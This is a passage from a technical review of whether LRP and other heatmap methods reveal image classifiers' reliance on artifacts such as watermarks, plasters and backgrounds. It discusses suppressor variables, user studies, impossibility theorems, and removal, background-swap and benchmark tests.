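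Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a medical version of the problem. A model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain may also need a measurement from an unaffected region to remove noise. A heatmap may then highlight both regions, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that the unaffected region is diseased.

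An artifact associated with the label needs different treatment from one that the model subtracts. Wilming and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that attribution methods do not distinguish the two. A developer who saw a red watermark and forced the network to ignore it would remove a shortcut in the first case, but in the second might remove the network's means of compensating for the watermark. Clark and colleagues advise against correcting the second kind of network, since it may lose accuracy for no benefit.

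The 50/50 networks may have learned to suppress the watermark, since it had an RIW of about 1.7, yet they did almost as well with it as without it. But suppression cannot be the main explanation for the whole experiment, because the networks trained without watermarks had an even higher RIW and no reason to learn to subtract one.

### Must an important feature be informative?

Whether relevance on a suppressor counts as an error depends on what the explanation is for. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should first define that purpose formally, then define what a correct explanation is, and only then design and test methods. Without such a definition, researchers can easily mistake a heatmap that looks sensible for a correct one.

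Wilming and colleagues proposed that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. LRP does not satisfy this condition. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LRP's scores in a linear model reduce to the weights, which are 1 and −1 in the watermark example. The basic rule actually multiplies the weights by the inputs, giving 4 and −3, but the suppressor receives a large score either way.

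This condition is too strict if it applies to each feature separately. For example, a watermark might appear only on dogs photographed by day and cats photographed at night. If it is on half the dogs and half the cats, it has no association with the label by itself. Together with the lighting, it identifies the class perfectly, and a network that uses this combination has learned a shortcut. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that features together can provide information that none provides alone.

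There is a method for removing suppressors from explanations of linear models, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. As Gjølbye and colleagues describe it, the method replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the watermark example the output is the animal's signal *s*. If the watermark's brightness is unrelated to *s*,

$$\text{Cov}(x_1,\, x_1 - x_2) = \text{Var}(s), \qquad \text{Cov}(x_2,\, x_1 - x_2) = 0$$

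so the suppressor gets nothing. Gjølbye and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear models by approximating the model with a linear one around each picture. On test images with known answers, made from simple shapes and noise, their version gave fewer false positives than the alternatives.

However, the covariance can also highlight features that the model does not use. If a third input always equals *s* but has a weight of zero in the model, changing it does not affect the output, yet its covariance with the output is the same as that of $x_1$. Similarly, if the boats in a collection of images are always on water, the method could highlight the water for a model that uses only the hull. The covariance identifies informative features better than LRP does, but it can be worse at showing which features the model relies on.

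The same difference in purpose affects how researchers evaluate LRP. Clark and colleagues object that tests which delete the most relevant pixels reward methods for highlighting suppressors. They are right that this happens, because deleting a suppressor can change the output a great deal. Rewarding this is appropriate when the goal is to learn what the model uses, but it is not enough when the goal is to find shortcuts.

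### Did the networks respond to the watermark?

Networks trained without watermarks had not learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, but the unfamiliar pattern still affected their scores. The area under the ROC curve for these networks fell from 0.898 on unmarked pictures to 0.871 when half of each class had the watermark. Some relevance on the watermark was therefore justified rather than misleading.

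The area fell further, to 0.847, when most of the marked pictures were dogs. The watermark therefore probably pushed these networks' scores towards "cat" on average, because a push towards "dog" would have made this test set easier. In the 80/20 networks, it pushed scores towards "dog". Signed heatmaps for "dog" might have shown the watermark in blue for the first group and in red for the 80/20 networks. Clark and colleagues took absolute values because they wanted a measure of importance that did not depend on the class, but this removed the signs that might have distinguished the two groups.

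Including the signs of the relevance scores would not necessarily have made their sizes match the networks' reliance on the watermark. Between the unmarked pictures and the 50/50 test set, performance fell by 0.073 for the 80/20 networks, 0.027 for the networks trained without watermarks and 0.006 for the 50/50 networks. If these losses are a rough guide to reliance, LRP correctly gave the watermark the least relevance in the 50/50 networks, but wrongly gave it more in the networks trained without watermarks than in the 80/20 networks.

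All of this is inferred from averages over whole test sets. Clark and colleagues had every test picture with and without the watermark, so for each one they could have compared the watermark's relevance with the difference in score between the two versions. The paper does not report this comparison, so it does not directly measure how well LRP relevance tracks the model's reliance on the watermark.

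The RIW also does not measure relevance on the animals. It compares the watermark with the whole picture, much of which may be empty background. If the watermark holds 24 per cent of the relevance, an animal that fills 30 per cent of the picture could hold 60 per cent and be just as prominent. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that in some pictures the animals may have received at least as much relevance as the watermark. They reply that anyone inspecting the heatmaps would still notice the watermark and probably misread it, which is a fair point about how people use heatmaps.

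The choice of rules is another limitation. Clark and colleagues chose to keep default settings and used the same α and β as Lapuschkin and colleagues. When these settings are used throughout a network, heatmaps tend to converge and depend little on the later layers. In this study, however, the alpha-beta rule separated the 80/20 networks from the 50/50 ones slightly better than the epsilon rule did. The networks also used batch normalisation, and Clark and colleagues do not mention merging it with the convolutions, which can change which region receives more relevance.

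LRP's developers might well raise these points. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, praise the method's performance "provided the method is used to its full potential". But they wrote this a month before the watermark study, and no published reply to that study seems to have appeared by December 2026. Clark and colleagues make a good argument against tuning. A developer looking for an unknown artifact has no correct heatmap to tune towards, and settings that favour cats and dogs may hide other features that the network uses. This argument does not apply to a composite chosen in advance. Until someone repeats the experiment with one, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from LRP in general and how much from these two versions.

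### Can salience explain the earlier discoveries?

If an object's visual salience drives its relevance score, some earlier successes of heatmaps may be coincidences. Clark and colleagues give the examples of brain lesions, which often stand out in scans, and cancer cells in tissue images. The same applies to benchmarks in which researchers plant a bright object and check whether the heatmap highlights it.

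Some of the earlier cases are hard to explain this way. Both models received the same PASCAL VOC horse picture with the same conspicuous copyright tag, but the tag was red only in the Fisher vector model's heatmap, not in the neural network's. The two heatmaps came from different rules, which may explain part of the difference, but the network's heatmap used the same α and β as the watermark study. A conspicuous mark therefore does not always attract relevance at these settings, at least in a network pretrained on ImageNet.

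The logo on the garbage trucks is a better comparison because Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP for all the models, and it highlighted the logo only for CLIP, the model whose accuracy the logo lowered most. Salience also probably doesn't explain why LRP highlighted the square that Hägele and colleagues planted in tissue images, since the square was hardly visible in some of them. These inferences come from a few selected cases, which don't show how often LRP highlights a harmless mark.

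A small experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that other kinds of heatmap may be less prone to this error. One network was trained to tell cats from cars on ordinary pictures, and another on pictures in which every car picture had a white 5×5-pixel square in the corner. On test pictures with the square, the first network's accuracy fell only from 86.5 to 83.5 per cent, and the strongest point of its heatmap was never inside the square. The second network's strongest point was inside the square in 96 per cent of the pictures when the heatmap was made with the plain gradient, and in all of them when it was made with Grad-CAM.

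This is consistent with the watermark study. The epsilon rule in effect multiplies by a pixel's brightness, and neither of these methods does. The textbook's test also counts only the strongest point, and a watermark can have twice the average relevance without containing that point. Finally, the square was a perfect clue to the class, whereas the watermark in the 80/20 pictures was wrong a fifth of the time.

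### Relevance, informativeness or reliance?

The study most undermines the inference that a feature LRP marks as relevant is informative about the class. In the 50/50 pictures, the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, yet LRP gave it nearly as much relevance as in the 80/20 pictures. A watermark highlighted in red is therefore poor evidence that the training data contain a misleading association. Counting how often the watermark appears in each class is a better test.

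Relevance is weaker evidence of reliance than many users assume, but the study does not refute the inference. The networks trained without watermarks did respond to them, and the 50/50 networks may have used the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect. The heatmaps did not show how strongly a network relied on the watermark, or whether it had learned a shortcut, was subtracting a nuisance or was reacting to something unfamiliar. These cases call for different remedies, and the last two may need none.

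The first claim, that LRP assigns a large share of the score to the watermark, is undisputed because it only describes the heatmap. But the reversed colours show that under the epsilon rule this share depends partly on how the software encodes pixels, which is unrelated to the picture's content.

These results matter most where a heatmap is the main evidence, as with VGG-16 and the copyright tag. They matter much less for the Fisher vector model, because editing the tag changed that model's decisions.

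## Can a clean heatmap rule out reliance on an artifact?

A network may rely on an artifact even when its heatmaps show nearly all the relevance on the object. Some artifacts are not confined to one part of the image, some lie on the object, and some affect the score by being absent. Others do not appear in the images that someone inspects. Experiments with planted artifacts also suggest that people often fail to reject a faulty model after seeing its heatmaps.

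### Artifacts without a location

Suppose that one hospital's X-ray machine produces brighter images, and that the hospital treats mostly older children. A network that estimates bone age from X-rays of the hand could then use overall brightness. In the simplest case it adds up all the pixel values with the same weight *w*, and the basic rule gives pixel *p* a relevance of

$$R_p = w\,x_p$$

Suppose a network estimates bone age by adding up the brightness of an X-ray's pixels. Its heatmap is then a copy of the X-ray. Bones are bright and the background is dark, so most of the relevance lies on the bones, as it should for a network that examines them. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) includes a brightness bias in bone-age X-rays among its test cases.

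Blur, colour casts and compression artifacts pose the same problem, because a heatmap gives each pixel one score and has no separate score for sharpness or lighting. In the experiment on animals and vehicles, LRP could score lightness only because Clark and colleagues had made it a separate input. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner, which may well affect the whole image.

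Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested several such artifacts. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They altered the pictures that had one label by blurring them, changing the brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network could do well only by using the alteration.

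Of 100 networks, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent, so nearly all of their attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five attribution methods tested, which did not include LRP, consistently placed it there. The best was SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the score among features. It placed an average of 69 per cent of attribution inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture.

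### Artifacts on the object

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use coloured handwritten digits in which colour and class have a correlation of 0.95 during training. A network that used only colour and a network that used only shape could both have all their relevance on the strokes of the digit. Medical images can contain similar artifacts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) counts pacemakers in chest X-rays as an artifact, and a pacemaker sits in the region a doctor would expect a network to examine for heart disease.

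A heatmap can also mark the right region without showing which property of that region the network used. When Achtibat and colleagues explained a network's age estimates for three faces, all three heatmaps emphasised the eyes. Concept relevance propagation suggested that the network had used large, round irises for a child, the visible white of the eye for a young adult and wrinkles for someone over 60. These cues are reasonable, but if most of the children's photographs had flash reflections in the pupils, the network could have used those instead, and the heatmap would still have marked the eyes.

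### Absence as evidence

A network trained on the *ISIC* skin-lesion photographs, where coloured patches (plasters) accompany benign lesions, can learn that a patch means "benign" and also that no patch means "malignant".

To see why LRP can miss the second rule, suppose one hidden neuron detects the lesion, with activation *l* = 2, and another detects patches, with activation *p*. The score for "malignant" is ReLU(*l* − *p*). Without a patch, *p* = 0 and the score is 2. The basic rule multiplies each weight by an activation, so it gives the whole score to the lesion detector and none to the patch detector. The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules also give the patch detector nothing, for the same reason. Adding a patch with *p* = 1 lowers the score to 1, and the basic rule then gives the lesion 2 and the patch −1. The patch's effect on "malignant" is therefore visible only in a picture that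 contains a patch, and the positive-only rule would hide it even there.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues tested this in *What is Missing?* (2026), using a version of *ISIC* in which every benign training picture had a coloured patch and no malignant one did. They trained one network normally. They trained a second with a penalty for attribution on the patch when explaining "benign", and a third that was also penalised for attribution on the patch when explaining "malignant" for the same pictures. The table gives, in per cent, the share of attribution on the patches in test pictures with the training pattern, and the accuracy on malignant lesions.

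| Training | Attribution on patches | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 99 | 0 |
| Penalty for "benign" | 8 | 88 | 17 |
| Penalty for both classes | 7 | 88 | 43 |

The second network's heatmaps would look nearly clean, yet a patch made it miss most malignant lesions. The third network relied on patches much less than the second, but the ordinary attribution fell only from 8 to 7 per cent. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their strategy removed the bias, because the third network did as well on pictures without patches as a network trained without the bias. But the fall from 88 to 43 per cent suggests that some reliance on patches remained, unless the patches hid parts of the lesions.

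Networks trained on ordinary photographs also respond to the absence of features. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small image patch into a random corner of each. In the VGG19 network, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch, and to 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. Channels that supported one dog breed often responded to the absence of features from similar breeds. To reveal such effects, Hesse and colleagues recommend also explaining a class's score on pictures of other classes and looking for negative attribution.

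In Zhou and colleagues' bird pictures, the attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the networks could use either.

### Artifacts missing from the inspected pictures

Delzer and Bender point out that a heatmap can look valid simply because the picture lacks the artifact. If one photograph in a hundred has a watermark, a viewer needs to look at about 300 randomly chosen heatmaps to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one marked picture, and must then still notice the watermark.

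*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses shortcuts that are rare or vary in position. Its method divides each picture into meaningful regions and summarises the attribution for each kind of region across many pictures. In the paper's tests, this method revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures.

Sometimes a heatmap marks the place where an artifact would have been. When the network in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that relied on a white square received pictures without it, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap still fell in the square's usual corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the plain gradient.

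The basic LRP rule could not mark the corner in this way if the software coded it as zero, because pixels with a value of zero always get zero relevance.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal an artifact the user does not know about. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds, and planted one of three artifacts in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

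They tested for reliance by adding the artifact to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction changed to the class associated with the artifact. If this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, they classed the network as relying on the artifact. To count as normal, a network had to stay below 10 per cent for all three artifacts.

The study covered four attribution methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation) but not LRP. It also covered TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example pictures, and influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on a prediction.

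The team made three comparisons of the heatmaps using the similarity measure SSIM. The table gives the range over the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Relying network's heatmap and the artifact's true region, marked pictures | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Relying and normal networks' heatmaps, clean pictures | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Relying and normal networks' heatmaps, marked pictures | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

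The first row shows that the heatmaps located the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. Results for the stripes resembled those for the tag, and blur was also harder to locate in the knee X-rays and dog photographs. But another table in the paper's appendix, apparently of the same comparison, gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in hand X-rays. The paper does not explain the difference, so the exact size of the gap between the tag and the blur is uncertain.

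The second row represents someone who doesn't know about the artifact and sees only clean pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reliably alert this person. On their scale, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ for three of the methods. But two normal networks might differ just as much, and the paper doesn't report how much they do. A developer with only one network would also have no second set of heatmaps for comparison.

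The third row concerns false alarms. A high value means that a normal network's heatmap resembles that of a network that relies on the artifact, so the two networks are hard to tell apart by their heatmaps.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct answer, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero between random images, so the score presumably depends heavily on how researchers construct and scale the heatmaps.

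Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to judge from a single heatmap whether a network relied on an artifact. The pictures showed simple shapes, the artifact was a square, a stripe or noise, and the heatmaps came from integrated gradients. For each artifact they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal ones, and kept 30 of each for testing. The classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on flat shapes and at least 98 per cent on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes it did almost as well when the picture contained neither the artifact nor the class associated with it, although the researchers could see no obvious sign of the artifact in those heatmaps.

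A clean-looking heatmap can therefore contain information that people miss. But the classifier had learned from networks with the same artifact it had to detect, so the experiment does not show how to detect unknown artifacts.

### How far does this apply to LRP?

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, did include LRP. They trained a model on images with all the birds against a sky background and all the dogs in a bamboo forest, then compared the heatmaps with a mask that assigned all the importance to the background. Similarity to this mask was 0.65 for LRP with the epsilon rule and 0.69 for a composite of LRP rules. The four methods in the 2022 study ranged from 0.58 to 0.70.

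Zhou and colleagues dispute the mask because they found that a network trained on these pictures could also do well on the animals alone. The mask is therefore a poor standard for ranking methods, but comparing heatmaps against it does show that LRP gave broadly similar results to the other methods. The 2022 findings about visible tags probably carry over to LRP, particularly to the basic rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. None of these studies tested LRP on blur. Ordinary LRP heatmaps cannot display sharpness as such, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

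### What people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study for each paper. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs with each model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating was 2 for a network that relied on the background and 4 for a normal network. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both networks.

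Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the faulty network did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected networks with other defects more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. A Clever Hans predictor classifies ordinary test pictures correctly, so its predictions give no such warning.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible artifacts. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, both groups gave a median rating of 3 to the network that relied on an artifact and 4 to the normal network. Uninformed participants who saw no explanation gave both networks a median of 4. The heatmaps may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network that relied on an artifact. Only informed participants who used TCAV rejected it, giving it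 a median rating of 2.

Neither study showed participants LRP heatmaps. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a separate study by Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP helped people understand an image classifier but was of limited use for predicting its output on new pictures. Achtibat and colleagues also tested LRP in their study of the black border. Participants rated its heatmaps among the clearest, but judged the border's influence less accurately with them than with Grad-CAM. With every method, they were better at recognising when the border had mattered than when it had not.

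No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people can discover an unknown artifact from LRP heatmaps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether gradient heatmaps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. It did not ask them to find an artifact, and people can trust a heatmap that fails to show one.

### Artifacts that researchers did not expect

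Researchers have nevertheless discovered artifacts using heatmaps. Bach and colleagues found the copyright tag on the horse pictures without having been told about it, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane borders by clustering heatmaps. The watermarks that Achtibat and colleagues found through a single filter are sometimes hard to see in the photographs, but the filter's heatmap marks them clearly.

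These discoveries are compatible with the user studies. The researchers were experts who could examine many heatmaps and follow up a suspicion, whereas the participants saw only a few and had to give a rating. We can't calculate a detection rate from the discoveries, because nobody knows how many artifacts the researchers missed. Most of the artifacts they found were visible marks in a definite place. One exception is the very fine image detail that Kauffmann and colleagues identified, but they needed an extension of LRP to find it.

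Vitry and colleagues search for unknown artifacts without relying on heatmaps. They break a network's activations into recurring patterns and, when the network makes a mistake, look for patterns that a small correction would add or remove. Suppressing the suspicious patterns raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points for birds photographed against land or water, and by up to 10.4 points for faces. For the faces, the patterns only partly matched the known bias, which was gender. The method needs labelled pictures that the network gets wrong, so it has few examples to analyse if almost all the available test pictures fit the misleading association.

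These artifacts were all accidental or planted for research, but a developer can also make explanations look clean without changing the predictions.

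## Which tests confirm or refute what a heatmap suggests?

When a heatmap marks a watermark in red, it suggests that the class score would fall if the watermark were removed. The heatmap can't confirm this, because it explains only the score for the original image. To test it, researchers edit the image, replace its background or retrain the model, and see how the output changes. These tests can also mislead, usually because they change more than the feature in question.

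### Same heatmap, different behaviour

Two networks can have the same heatmap and still respond differently when an artifact or object is deleted. In the earlier two-input network, with an artifact of strength 1 and an object of strength 2, the score was 5 and the basic rule gave them relevances of 5 and 0. A network that computes $5x_1$ has the same score and relevances, but deleting the artifact lowers its score to 0, compared with 2 for the earlier network. The positive-only rule also gives the same relevances, 3 and 2, to the earlier network and to one that computes $3x_1 + x_2$, but deleting the object leaves the first score at 5 and lowers the second to 3.

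Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its average output over a baseline, a set of reference inputs that may be just one black image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

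A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

Suppose a model has one input pixel, with a brightness of 0.8, and gives it a score of 1. The baseline is black, with a score of 0, so completeness fixes the attribution at 1. But the score might still be rising at 0.8, it might have levelled off at 0.5, or it might have peaked at 0.6 and now be falling. Brightening the pixel would raise the score in the first case, do nothing in the second and lower it in the third. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the picture and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Anyone who uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour therefore faces the limit

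$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both quantities refer to the worst case over all models in the class. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing. It may still do better on the networks that people actually train.

The theorem does not cover LRP. Bach and colleagues point out that LRP needs no second point besides the input image, so its relevances add up to the score and not to a difference from a baseline. The theorem also assumes one attribution per function, whereas LRP can give two heatmaps for the same function if two networks compute it by different steps. The basic rule in a ReLU network without biases comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, because the score for an all-zero input is 0 and the relevances therefore also add up to the difference from that baseline. But such networks are not flexible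 enough for the theorem, because doubling every input doubles the score. In a one-pixel image, the score could not level off or change direction as the pixel brightened from zero. The two-input examples establish a weaker result, that an LRP heatmap does not determine what happens when someone removes a feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions identified the features that most affected the output. On images, all five methods they tried performed close to chance. LRP was not among them, and a single pixel is much smaller than a watermark, so the experiment is weak evidence about visible tags.

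Some researchers recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a small sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer queries. Querying the model on one picture with and without the watermark shows whether the watermark affects the output for that picture.

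### Removing and inserting an artifact

Any edit can lower a score, because it hides something or leaves a visible seam. A removal test therefore needs a control edit of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture. The effect specific to the artifact is the difference between the two drops, which simplifies to

$$\Delta = f(x_{\text{control}}) - f(x_{\text{removed}})$$

If the score is 10 on the original picture, 6 without the artifact and 9 after the control edit, 3 of the 4 points lost by removing the artifact are specific to it. The control should use the same filling method and change the picture about as much as removing the artifact does. Painting sky blue over blue sky changes almost nothing, so it is a poor control for painting over white lettering.

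Several control edits are better than one. If the artifact's position matters no more to the classifier than comparable positions, removing the artifact has only a 1 in 20 chance of causing a larger drop than every one of 19 control edits at those positions. Repeating the test on many images shows whether the classifier relies on the artifact generally or only in a few images.

Removing a cue can fail to reveal that a model relies on it when the model has a second cue. Suppose a detector's horse score is the larger of two numbers, one for a tag and one for the animal's shape. Removing the tag from a clear picture of a horse may change nothing, but adding the tag to a picture of a car will raise the score. The horse-tag edits were convincing partly because they included both removal and insertion. Insertion also needs a control, such as different text with the same size and contrast. Without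 one, the test can't show whether the model relies on the tag or reacts to any unfamiliar lettering.

The result also depends on which output the tester records. If the score for "horse" before softmax is 10 points higher than the score for the only other class, its softmax value is 0.99995. Reducing that gap to 7 points lowers the softmax value only to 0.9991, so a tester who records only softmax values can miss a real effect.

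### Accuracy with and without the artifact

Editing individual pictures shows whether a model responds to an artifact, and accuracy on whole test sets shows how much that response matters. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli trained networks on pictures with a small circle, triangle or square in the background that indicated the class. They then tested the networks on three versions of a test set: with the same shapes, without shapes, and with each shape moved to the wrong class.

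On photographs of three dog breeds, an ordinary network had an average F1-score of 0.93 with the original shapes, 0.42 without them and 0.07 with the shapes swapped. (The paper's text gives the second score as 0.546, but its count of 89 correct answers out of 201 fits the 0.42 in its table.) The fall from 0.93 to 0.42 is hard to interpret alone because the breeds are difficult to tell apart, and a network trained without any shapes scored only 0.56. The result with swapped shapes is clearer. Guessing among three breeds would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 0.07 means the network followed the shape even when it didn't match the dog.

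If editing is impractical, a developer can compare existing pictures with and without the artifact, separately for each class. These pictures may differ in other ways, as the show-jumping photographs did. The groups may also be small. The standard test set for hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, contains only 180 blond men, according to Vitry and colleagues. If a network classifies half of them correctly, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

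Another test compares the model's heatmaps with those of a model trained on data where the artifact is not correlated with the class. If both models highlight the artifact equally, the correlation did not cause the highlighting. A difference supports the suspicion that the first model relies on the artifact only if it is larger than the usual variation between networks trained on the same data, so each version needs several training runs. In the watermark study, the heatmaps differed only slightly, so comparing how the two models respond to the same image edits is more informative.

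### Swapping the background

The natural way to test whether a classifier relies on context such as water is to move the object to a different background. Xiao and colleagues were among those who drew attention to classifiers' susceptibility to backgrounds in 2020. The Waterbirds dataset from the same year, which pastes birds from photographs onto water or land backgrounds, made the test routine. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

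Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report that a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way classified 93.6 per cent of the test birds correctly, but only 74.9 per cent in its worst group. When they left the two small groups out of the training data, these figures fell to 68.4 and 33.4 per cent. The problem also affects larger networks such as Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that classified 70.6 per cent of its worst group correctly even when prompted to ignore the background.

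Their own method makes the swaps automatically and uses them for training:

1. A small network learns to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 pictures in which someone has labelled each patch as one or the other.
2. A generative model fills the hole that each bird leaves behind.
3. The software pastes birds onto random backgrounds, after resizing, shifting and rotating them, and the classifier trains on the results.

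Even without the two small groups, this raised the worst-group accuracy to about 92 per cent, 13.1 points above the next-best method. So the classifier could learn to recognise the birds well from these pictures, and the ordinary network failed because the type of bird coincided with the type of background.

The same composites can test a finished classifier, but pasting leaves cut edges and mismatched lighting, which can themselves lower accuracy. A fair control is to paste each boat onto the water from another boat picture. If accuracy is 90 per cent on the original photographs, 85 per cent on other water and 60 per cent on sand, pasting accounts for 5 points and the change of scene for about 25. Roder and Schweighofer found that filling the hole left by a removed object with scrambled pixels, or leaving it unfilled, often worked nearly as well for training, but in a test a boat-shaped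 hole would still reveal the answer.

Swapping the background changes all of it at once, so the test cannot show whether the classifier used the water, the horizon or a tag in the corner. The heatmap can suggest which part to edit next.

### Pixel-flipping

Pixel-flipping tests the heatmap as a ranking of the pixels. The software replaces the most relevant pixel or region first, then the next, and records the score after each step. If $x^{(0)}$ is the original picture and $x^{(k)}$ the picture after *k* replacements, the average drop is

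$$A = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Suppose the score starts at 10 and three replacements in order of relevance lower it to 6, 4 and 3. The average drop, counting the starting point as 0, is (0 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25. If a random order gives 9, 7 and 5, its average drop is 2.25, so the heatmap does better than chance. Arras and colleagues add that the ideal comparison would also include the best possible order, found by searching for the replacements that lower the score fastest.

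A good result on a pixel-removal test means that the highlighted pixels tend to matter to the classifier's score. It doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the artifact, because the score may fall mainly when the object is removed. A large object can also dominate the average over removal steps, where a small watermark contributes only one step.

The edited pictures are also unlike anything in the training data. Adding forty grey squares to a photograph may lower the score because the network reacts to the squares, not because it needed what they cover. Remove and Retrain addresses this by replacing the top-ranked pixels in every training picture and training a new network on the results, so that the squares are familiar. However, retraining tests whether the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the picture lacks, more than whether the original network relied on them.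 If every boat is on water and the original network used only the water, a new network could learn to use hulls and lose no accuracy.

A better way to test a specific suspicion is to repeat the edit with several fills, such as blur, an average colour and a generated background. If the effect persists with all of them, it is unlikely to come from any one fill.

Counterfactual explanations use a generative model to make a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's decision, which avoids crude edits. In an example from Delzer and Bender, a classifier labelled a face "not smiling". The counterfactual left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder, and the label changed to "smiling". This is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the watermark, and nobody had to identify the watermark in advance. However, a poor generator may flip the decision by adding faint noise, which reveals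 nothing about the features the classifier uses.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Some benchmarks avoid editing images by using ones where the relevant region is already known. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The scenes come with about 140,000 questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 of these questions, only one object matters. A network has to use that object to answer correctly, and the grey surface is uninformative by design.

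They compared eleven methods on a 12-layer network that answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. The mass score is the share of relevance on the target object. For an object containing K pixels, the rank score is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that lie on the object. The table shows averages over the simple questions that the network answered correctly.

| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, all objects |
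|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive-only with box rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, positive-only throughout | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

When the network was almost certain of its answer, LRP's mass score rose to 0.90. On complex questions, with the strictest choice of relevant objects, the score was 0.82. These results show that LRP can find the right object among several, but they depend heavily on the choice of rules. Using the epsilon rule in every layer gave very poor results.

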